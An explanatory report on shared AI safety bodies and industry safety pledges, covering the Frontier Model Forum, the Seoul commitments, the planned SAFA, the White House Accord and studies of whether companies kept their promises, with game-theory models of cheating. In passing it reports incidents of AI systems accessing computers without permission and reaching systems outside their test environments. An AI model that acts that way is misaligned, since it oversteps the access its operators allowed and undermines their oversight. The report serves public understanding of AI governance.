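# Who should lead a shared AI safety body, and would its members keep their promises?

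## What shared safety bodies have frontier AI developers built or proposed?

A shared AI safety body is an organisation that competing AI companies set up to agree, test or enforce safety practices among themselves. A fairly weak one, the Frontier Model Forum, has existed since 2023. In 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems accessed computers without permission, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a stronger one and looking for someone to lead it. Nearly all of these companies' safety agreements so far are voluntary. A leader without legal powers has to rely on being believed, so the choice of leader matters more than it would at an ordinary regulator. It is also unclear whether the companies would keep their promises if doing so became expensive.

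Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The American ones mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Which companies qualify changes as the most capable models improve, and who should decide this is one of the disputed points about the new body.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its own members, with or without government supervision. AI executives repeatedly cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as an example. TechCentral describes it as a private, industry-funded body that regulates Wall Street under US government oversight. Most American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to do business with the public. An AI company that says it wants "a FINRA for AI"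 might want private funding, compulsory membership and government oversight, or only some of these.

The usual argument for a shared safety body, rather than leaving each company to be careful by itself, is that the companies face a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. The same problem can arise at a seated concert. Everyone can see while everyone sits, but if one person stands for a better view, the people behind have to stand too, and soon the whole audience is standing with roughly the view it had before. Anyone who sits back down can't see the stage. The first person to stand is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' restraint without showing any.

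A developer that holds a model back for a month of safety tests loses little if its rivals wait too, but could lose a great deal if they don't. A shared safety body is meant to get all of them to wait.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. McKay reports in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director* that a few months later they appointed Chris Meserole as its first executive director and launched a $10 million fund for independent research into safety techniques. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum by July 2026.

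The Forum supports research, documents good practice, and gives members a way to tell one another about dangerous capabilities and weaknesses they find in their models. This is useful work that rivals do not naturally do. But the Forum does not decide whether a model may go on sale, and it has no published scale of penalties for members that ignore its advice.

Next, in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom. The commitments were a set of promises and did not create an organisation. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and a few others signed later.

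Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, or levels of severe risk that the company would regard as intolerable unless it could reduce them. It also had to explain how the company would look for such risks before and during training and before release, and what it would do if it found that a model had reached a threshold. In the strongest clause, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard was good enough. They also promised to give someone inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry out these commitments, and to report progress publicly except where that would create a risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

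Taken literally, the promise to stop is about as large as a company can make, but each company writes its own thresholds, measures its own models against them and decides whether it has crossed one. Two companies can therefore sign the same words and have quite different obligations. The commitments also include no penalty for a signatory that publishes no framework, or publishes one and then disregards it.

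### Hassabis's proposal and the order that stalled

The push for something firmer grew out of export controls that the US government placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to TechCentral, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. Other developers could see that the same thing might happen to them.

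In July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and at the time its chief executive, published a proposal for a standards body that would examine the most capable models before release. (In August he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts to spend more time on policy, and he now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) The body would be modeled on FINRA, with industry funding, a largely independent board and US government backing. It would test for the most dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, biological weapons, and deception or other problems from systems that act on their own.

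Under the plan, developers would at first voluntarily hand over their models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government would make passing them a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, including foreign models and those available for download. Start-ups and university projects would be exempt. Hassabis thought developers would take part in the voluntary stage partly for the status, telling the news outlet Axios that the "frontier" label would be a "prestige kind of asset".

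Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all praised Hassabis's plan, with Musk calling it a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a stronger design, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral quotes a sceptic, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission. Wheeler compared the plan with international bodies such as the Basel committee on banking, which succeeded because ignoring them was costly. If companies may choose whether to comply, Wheeler argued, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". This is a fair objection to the plan's first stage but a much weaker one to the second, where the law would require compliance. Neither stage included a good way for an American body to get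 Chinese developers to submit their models.

For a few weeks the second stage looked possible. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion over rules for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Officials had also considered a joint public-private regulator and had gone as far as drafting an executive order, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the technology publication The Information.

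The order was never issued. In 李's account, it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts may well be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved. Congress, with elections due in November, was also moving slowly.

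The companies went ahead with their part of the FINRA model without the government's part, which had dropped out for reasons that had little to do with whether it was a good idea.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were holding talks before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body was provisionally named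 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA would operate without government oversight.

李 gives the fullest account of what SAFA would do, and lists four jobs.

- SAFA would support outside testing of models before their developers release them.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their test environments, and a common rule would at least make such disclosures comparable.
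- It would spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. This sounds like clerical work but may be the most important of the four, given how much the Seoul signatories left to their own judgement. A promise to stop at an "intolerable" risk means little to an outsider until somebody other than the company fixes what intolerable is.
- It would certify the firms and individuals who audit developers, so that a company could not call just anyone an independent auditor.

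The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. The US government already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Some in the group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complicated models and wanted to add further tests. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

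Which developers SAFA would cover was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models (those anyone may download and run) were not expected to be in the first round, though a sufficiently capable model could bring its developer under the standards later. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, with the three largest developers writing rules for competitors who had no say in them. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who writes the guardrails, not to having them, and the charge will be hard to rebut while membership remains undefined. A different complaint, which 李 attributes to someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, is that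 companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by creating institutions that do little about the risk.

It is unknown what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. Stan notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. 李 says the aim is a body that could take a direct part in testing and would have more power than the Forum to carry things through, but the Forum has no penalties at all.

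It is also unclear how far the plan for SAFA (a provisional name) has progressed. The working group has discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October 2026, but no company announcement or major news report confirms this or names a head of the body. On current evidence, SAFA is still a plan and has no leader.

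### The White House Accord

Five days after the SAFA report, President Trump brought the industry to the White House and secured a separate agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine lists the six signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list.

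The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
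2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and sees to it that the company puts things right.

The National Law Review points out that this arrangement is familiar. Banks and listed companies have long used such layers, on the principle that managers should not be the only people judging whether management's controls work. The arrangement also suits companies that dislike joint rules. The Accord starts from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Zuckerberg's argument. Only days earlier, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety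 Body By Early 2027* (2026) had described him as rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The signatories' only joint commitment is to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It imposes no penalties, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance. The National Law Review describes other large gaps. The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no audit method, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. A company may hire and pay its own evaluator, keep the report private, and tell the public that all is well. The board committee has no instructions about what to do if an auditor reports something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no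 single testing method, so even honest audits at two companies might not be comparable.

The signatories did agree that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that participants interpreted the document very differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

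The Accord had no timetable for two months, until the White House published one on the evening of 3 December 2026, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force that day. The December statement, as published by CNA (2026), lists SpaceX instead of xAI; Musk runs both. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Date | What each company is to do |
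|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the board's independent committee to review how well the company is complying |

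Dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the pledges are still voluntary, and as Stan observes, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting. Certifying auditors is one of SAFA's four planned jobs, but SAFA does not appear to exist yet, so the companies are due to choose their auditors before any shared body has decided who is qualified.

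Someone also has to check whether the companies keep their promises. In early November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the Accord. The obvious candidate is CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At the time of the report, it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has said the task force will itself audit how the companies carry out the Accord. In the interview covered by The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, he also spoke of working with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission under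 existing civil and criminal law. Existing law carries penalties, but a company can break a promise in the Accord without breaking a law. Legal experts also warn that existing law will be hard to apply, because legislators wrote the rules on product liability and hacking without AI models in mind.

### Other promises at the end of 2026

In November ten AI companies and six governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Cohere among the companies, and Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the governments. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, follow common technical standards, and shut systems down when things go wrong. It is unclear how anyone would enforce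 these commitments. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Cohere signed even though its chief executive had called the American group a cartel two months earlier, which suggests that the objection was to who was included in that group.

On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, an initiative of King Charles III. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. According to The National, the principles are not meant to shape a future system of regulation.

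Membership varies across these efforts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are part of all five of the Forum, the Seoul commitments, the SAFA plan, the Accord and the Paris call. Microsoft helped found the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, but it is not in the group planning SAFA and did not sign the Paris call. Google is helping plan SAFA but did not sign the Paris call. xAI signed in Seoul and at the White House but has not joined the Forum.

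## Why might a developer break a promise that its rivals keep?

If several developers promise to test their models before release, one of them could secretly skip some tests, reach customers a few weeks early, and still benefit from the safer market that the others' caution produces. Whether this is profitable depends on how soon the others find out, how they respond, and how much the company values future earnings. Economists study such problems as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly.

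### A small model of cheating

Suppose a developer earns R in each period of, say, three months if everyone keeps the promise. If it alone breaks the promise, it earns T per period until the others notice. They then stop keeping the promise too, the agreement collapses for good, and everyone earns P per period from then on. Cheating is tempting because T is larger than R, but everyone prefers the agreement to its collapse because R is larger than P.

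The discount factor, δ (delta), is what a dollar of next period's earnings is worth to the company today. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents. The detection rate, q, is the chance in each period that the others notice a breach.

A developer that always keeps the promise can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Call the value of cheating V. The cheat earns T now. By next period there is a probability q that the agreement has collapsed, which leaves a future worth P / (1 − δ). Otherwise nobody has noticed, and the cheat is back where it started with a future worth V. So

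V = T + δ[qP / (1 − δ) + (1 − q)V]

Solving for V, and requiring that R / (1 − δ) be at least as large, gives the condition for keeping the promise:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

A company that cheats gains T − R in each period before the others notice and loses R − P in each period afterwards. The loss matters less if the company is impatient (low δ) or hard to catch (low q).

If R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q). If the others always notice a breach within one period, q is 1 and δ must be at least 0.5. If q is 0.25, a breach goes unnoticed for about a year on average, and δ must be at least 0.8. Low values of q are realistic because outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to disclose, and developers sometimes disclose it late.

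Even 0.8 is a low threshold by ordinary business standards. A company that discounts future earnings at 12% a year has a δ of about 0.97 per quarter. If discounting were the only factor, a promise would hold even with fairly poor monitoring.

But some people in the industry expect the race to end, because they think the first developer whose AI can do most of the work of improving itself will pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. Earnings from an agreement would be worth nothing after that, so a company that sees a chance h of the race ending in any given quarter has a δ of about 0.97 × (1 − h). With q at 0.25, the company gains more by breaking the promise than by keeping it once h passes about 18%, which roughly means it thinks the race will probably be over within a year. With perfect detection, that threshold rises to about 48%.

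The same belief also raises T, because a few weeks' head start might decide everything. Raising T from 5 to 7 increases the required δ from 0.5 to 0.67 when detection is perfect, and from 0.8 to 0.89 when q is 0.25.

*Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to improve itself. A company that takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously has the best reason to want this promise and also the strongest temptation to break it.

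The model also assumes that the others would punish a breach by giving up the agreement. This lowers their own payoffs by R − P as well, so a cheat might reasonably expect them to forgive the breach instead. A penalty that falls only on the cheat is more credible, and it can deter cheating if it is large enough.

### When each company would wait if the others did

A developer may not be tempted to cheat at all. Managers who think a rushed model could do enormous damage, including to their own company, might gladly wait if they were sure their rivals were waiting too. But a company that would rather wait will still rush if it doubts that its rivals are waiting. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

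Suppose a developer earns 3 if it and its rival both hold back, 2 if it rushes while the rival holds back, 1 if both rush, and 0 if it holds back alone. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than one half.

Mutual restraint is harder to sustain in a large group. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if everyone joins in, and a developer thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back. With two rivals, as in the group planning SAFA, the chance that both hold back is 64%. With five, as among the signatories of the Accord, the chance that all hold back is 33%, so a level of trust that justifies restraint in the small group is far too low to justify it in the large one.

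In an assurance game, a leader can do a lot without the power to punish anyone. The body's head can collect each company's promise privately, announce them all together, set a common starting date and confirm afterwards that everyone has started. A lead developer can settle its rivals' doubts by moving first. When Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, as ETV Bharat reported. This fits the assurance game, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a bigger one.

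None of this works on a company that wants to cheat. If T really is larger than R, a lead developer that goes first gives its rivals a chance to take advantage, and a head who announces that everyone is complying lets the cheat know that this is a good time to break its promise. The head then has to change the incentives, using better inspections to raise q and penalties to reduce what a breach is worth.

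The head of the body can't find out by asking whether a company would cheat even if its rivals kept their promises, because a company that planned to cheat would also promise to hold back if the others did. It seems safer to prepare for cheating, because inspections good enough to catch a cheat will also reassure a company that only worries about its rivals cheating.

### Racing to the precipice

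If a developer would keep a promise only to avoid future losses, it has no reason to keep it in a race that happens once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much care developers would take in such a race.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

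In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Teams therefore take more care when capability matters more relative to corner-cutting (high μ), and less when there are more teams (high n) or they dislike one another more (high e).

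The danger grows when teams learn their own capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When every team also knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team still wins. Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. It therefore takes full precautions when its lead is large enough, but almost none when the second team is close behind.

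Putting numbers into their formulas, with μ = 2, gives these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, and treating a rival's success as no better than a disaster is extreme. The comparisons are more useful. In the model, it is always safest for developers to know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Knowing both is usually worse than knowing only one's own, although the reverse can be true when both μ and enmity are low. Real developers sell their models and publish test scores, so they are probably closest to the right-hand column, except for whatever they haven't yet released.

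The cheating model and the race model concern different kinds of information, so their results don't conflict. In the cheating model, q measures how well developers can see whether their rivals are complying, and a higher q helps keep them to their promises, while the race model is about seeing how far along rivals are. A shared body could try to provide the first kind of information without the second, by confirming that a member has finished its tests without revealing how capable the tested model is. That would be hard to do well, because a test for dangerous capabilities is still a test of capabilities, and a member that saw only a pass mark might not trust it. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

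They have simpler advice on the enmity between teams and the number of teams, which is that agreeing on common aims, sharing discoveries or merging usually reduces the risk. A shared safety body does a little of this, but the companies remain competitors.

### What members gain by staying in

The cheating model so far includes only the payoffs from the agreement itself, but membership may bring other benefits. Suppose they are worth 1 per period to a member, who loses them when the others notice a breach. A developer then earns 4 while it complies, 6 while it cheats unnoticed and 1 afterwards. The required δ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 with perfect detection, and from 0.8 to 0.73 when q is 0.25. Benefits that a developer would keep after breaking its promise don't lower the required δ.

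By this test, reputation and customers are good reasons to stay in the body. A hospital or bank choosing between AI systems can't inspect them very well and might treat membership as a sign of care. The body would have to publish its findings for these customers to learn of a breach.

Insurance could work in a similar way. Insurers have little history from which to price the damage an AI system might do, and they could offer better terms to a developer whose auditors the body had certified. A developer that lost its certification would pay more for cover, or perhaps get none. This depends on insurers being willing to cover the large risks.

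Lighter regulation is probably the benefit that executives care about most, but it is the weakest of the four deterrents to cheating. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that President Trump stressed that the industry will police itself. If a working body keeps Congress from passing stricter laws, every American developer benefits, including those that never joined. The usual remedy is to give the benefit only to members, for example by letting their certified audits satisfy a legal requirement that outsiders have to meet in a slower way. This works only if a government is willing to write such a requirement.

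Membership also carries legal risk. Thomas reports that Amodei asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace, and that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs suing four of Meta's rivals are already raising fears of a cartel in court, using much the same argument that Zuckerberg gave for not joining those companies.

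### Why Meta and others stay outside

Zuckerberg opposes a joint body because he thinks a developer should be careful whatever its rivals do. In a post on 15 September 2026, he wrote that trust and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) were beginning to set AI products apart, that a lab which neglects alignment "will fall behind", and that a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant" liability. He gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to make it safer, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.

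If he is right, T is smaller than R, so a company would hold back even if its rivals rushed, and a shared body would have no collective-action problem to solve. This is plausible for an agent that leaks a customer's files, because the customer will notice and leave. It is much less plausible for a harm that falls on people who aren't customers, or one so large that the company couldn't pay for it. Liability is limited in the second case because a company can't lose more than it has.

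Zuckerberg declined to join, and he also reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Yet two weeks after his post he signed the Accord, which he called a starting point for industry-wide standards (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own safety. Zuckerberg had already said that Meta used outside evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too", so signing committed Meta to little that it didn't already say it was doing. Under SAFA, by contrast, three of Meta's competitors would write the first rules.

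Meta has also been slower than its rivals to let others examine its models. In June 2026, Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* described it as the only major American developer that had not agreed to voluntary government testing, though the company said it hoped to sign soon. Meta may also have a competitive motive, since a developer that is behind could gain if the leaders slow down and it doesn't. Zuckerberg would dispute this, having said that Meta already devotes most of its computing power to products rather than self-improving AI. If that is true, a slowdown aimed at self-improvement would affect Meta less than its rivals, and he objects mainly to letting them set the rules.

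Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposes a slowdown. He has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that these companies use to compete, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

Developers of open models have different reasons for breaking a promise. Several safeguards that a body might require, such as watching how customers use a model or switching it off after an incident, don't work once copies are on other people's computers. Developers can still test a model before release, but a small one that gives its model away has little revenue to pay for testing. Some breaches are easy to spot because anyone can test the published model, but by then nobody can recall it.

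Outsiders also can't easily tell what they would be joining. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

Companies outside the agreement can take customers while the members wait, so three companies that would otherwise keep a promise may break it because a fourth never made it. If losing customers cuts R from 3 to 2 and leaves T and P unchanged, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with perfect detection, and from 0.8 to 0.92 when q is 0.25.

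### An experiment on joining

Whether people will form a body that leaves someone out depends partly on fairness. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested this in a laboratory in Amsterdam for *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Their 164 subjects played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. In one version, each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each of the four players. Contributing a point therefore left the giver 0.6 points worse off but earned the group 1.6 points in total.

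In some groups, players could first form an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. Each player said whether they were willing to join, and the organisation formed only if all the willing players then voted yes. Its members shared a small cost of 2 points. Anyone outside could contribute nothing and still collect from the pool.

With three members, each earns 23.3 points, more than the 20 everyone gets if nobody contributes. The outsider earns 44. With only two members, each earns 15, so the organisation isn't worth having. If players care only about their own points, the clearest prediction is that exactly three will join and the fourth will benefit without contributing.

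When three players were willing, the organisation formed only 23% of the time. In the other cases, at least one of the three voted against it, even though all three would have earned more with it than with no contributions. When all four were willing, it formed 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. In a second version, the pool was more productive, so two members were enough to make the organisation worthwhile. It formed 37% of the time with three willing players and 91% with four. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that many people would rather have no organisation than one that lets somebody else free-ride, and they point to a similar reaction outside the laboratory. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he doubted that the protocol could succeed without the Americans.

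Being able to form an organisation still raised contributions. In the first version, players who could form one contributed an average of 10.6 points a round, against 5.0 for those who couldn't. Among players who couldn't, contributions fell from 12.4 in the first round to 0.7 in the last. Even among those who could, contributions dropped in the final round, from a peak of 15.3 to 11. The cheating model predicts cheating at that point, because players have no future earnings left to protect.

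Larger groups formed organisations much less often. In Detemple and Kosfeld's follow-up, *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, groups of four formed one in 39% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of twelve in 11%. About a fifth of the players always voted against an organisation that left even a few people out. One such vote was enough to block it, and 90% of the groups of twelve contained at least one of these players, compared with 42% of the groups of four.

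Companies may be less stubborn than students. Their managers answer to shareholders, who might prefer a profitable but unequal arrangement to none. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept planning SAFA without Meta, which most groups of three in the experiment would have refused to do, though SAFA has not yet asked them to give anything up. Their resolve will matter more when a test result requires one of them to delay a model while Meta releases its own. The companies could agree that the most demanding promises take effect only once every rival on a named list has signed. That would protect the early members, but it would also give every company on the list a veto.

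## Have AI developers kept the safety promises they made together?

AI developers have made two large sets of joint safety promises that are old enough to check, one to the White House in 2023 and one in Seoul in 2024. Nobody had the job of inspecting compliance with either, so the evidence comes from academics, non-profit groups and campaigners who score what the companies publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

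Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy
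- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to large problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

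The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that make them still averaged 84%, higher than for any other promise. Six of those eight help to run an industry coalition with a common technical standard for labelling files. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which helps to promote the models.

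The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored more than two out of three.) Some of these zeros may be unfair, because a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The second-worst result was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy doesn't make sense here, because people won't report flaws for a reward they haven't heard of, so a company that didn't mention a reward probably didn't offer one.

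Companies could nominally keep their promise to share information just by joining a forum for it, and all 16 did so through a consortium set up by the US government. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave its testers access to their models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. This gap is only weak evidence that belonging to a shared body makes companies behave better. The Forum's members are large developers that publish a lot, and Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 points largely for Forum membership. They also found that the first seven signatories scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later (69% against 45%), and they suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the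 promises better.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because each signatory either published a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 or didn't. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a running list of the frameworks. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four companies have joined the original sixteen signatories.

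Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a frontier AI safety policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42 (from the United Arab Emirates), Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories are among those that failed to publish a policy.

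Some of the twelve were late. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that was mostly placeholders, and it did not publish a fuller version until August. NVIDIA seems to have been late too, since an earlier copy of METR's list includes the other eleven but not NVIDIA.

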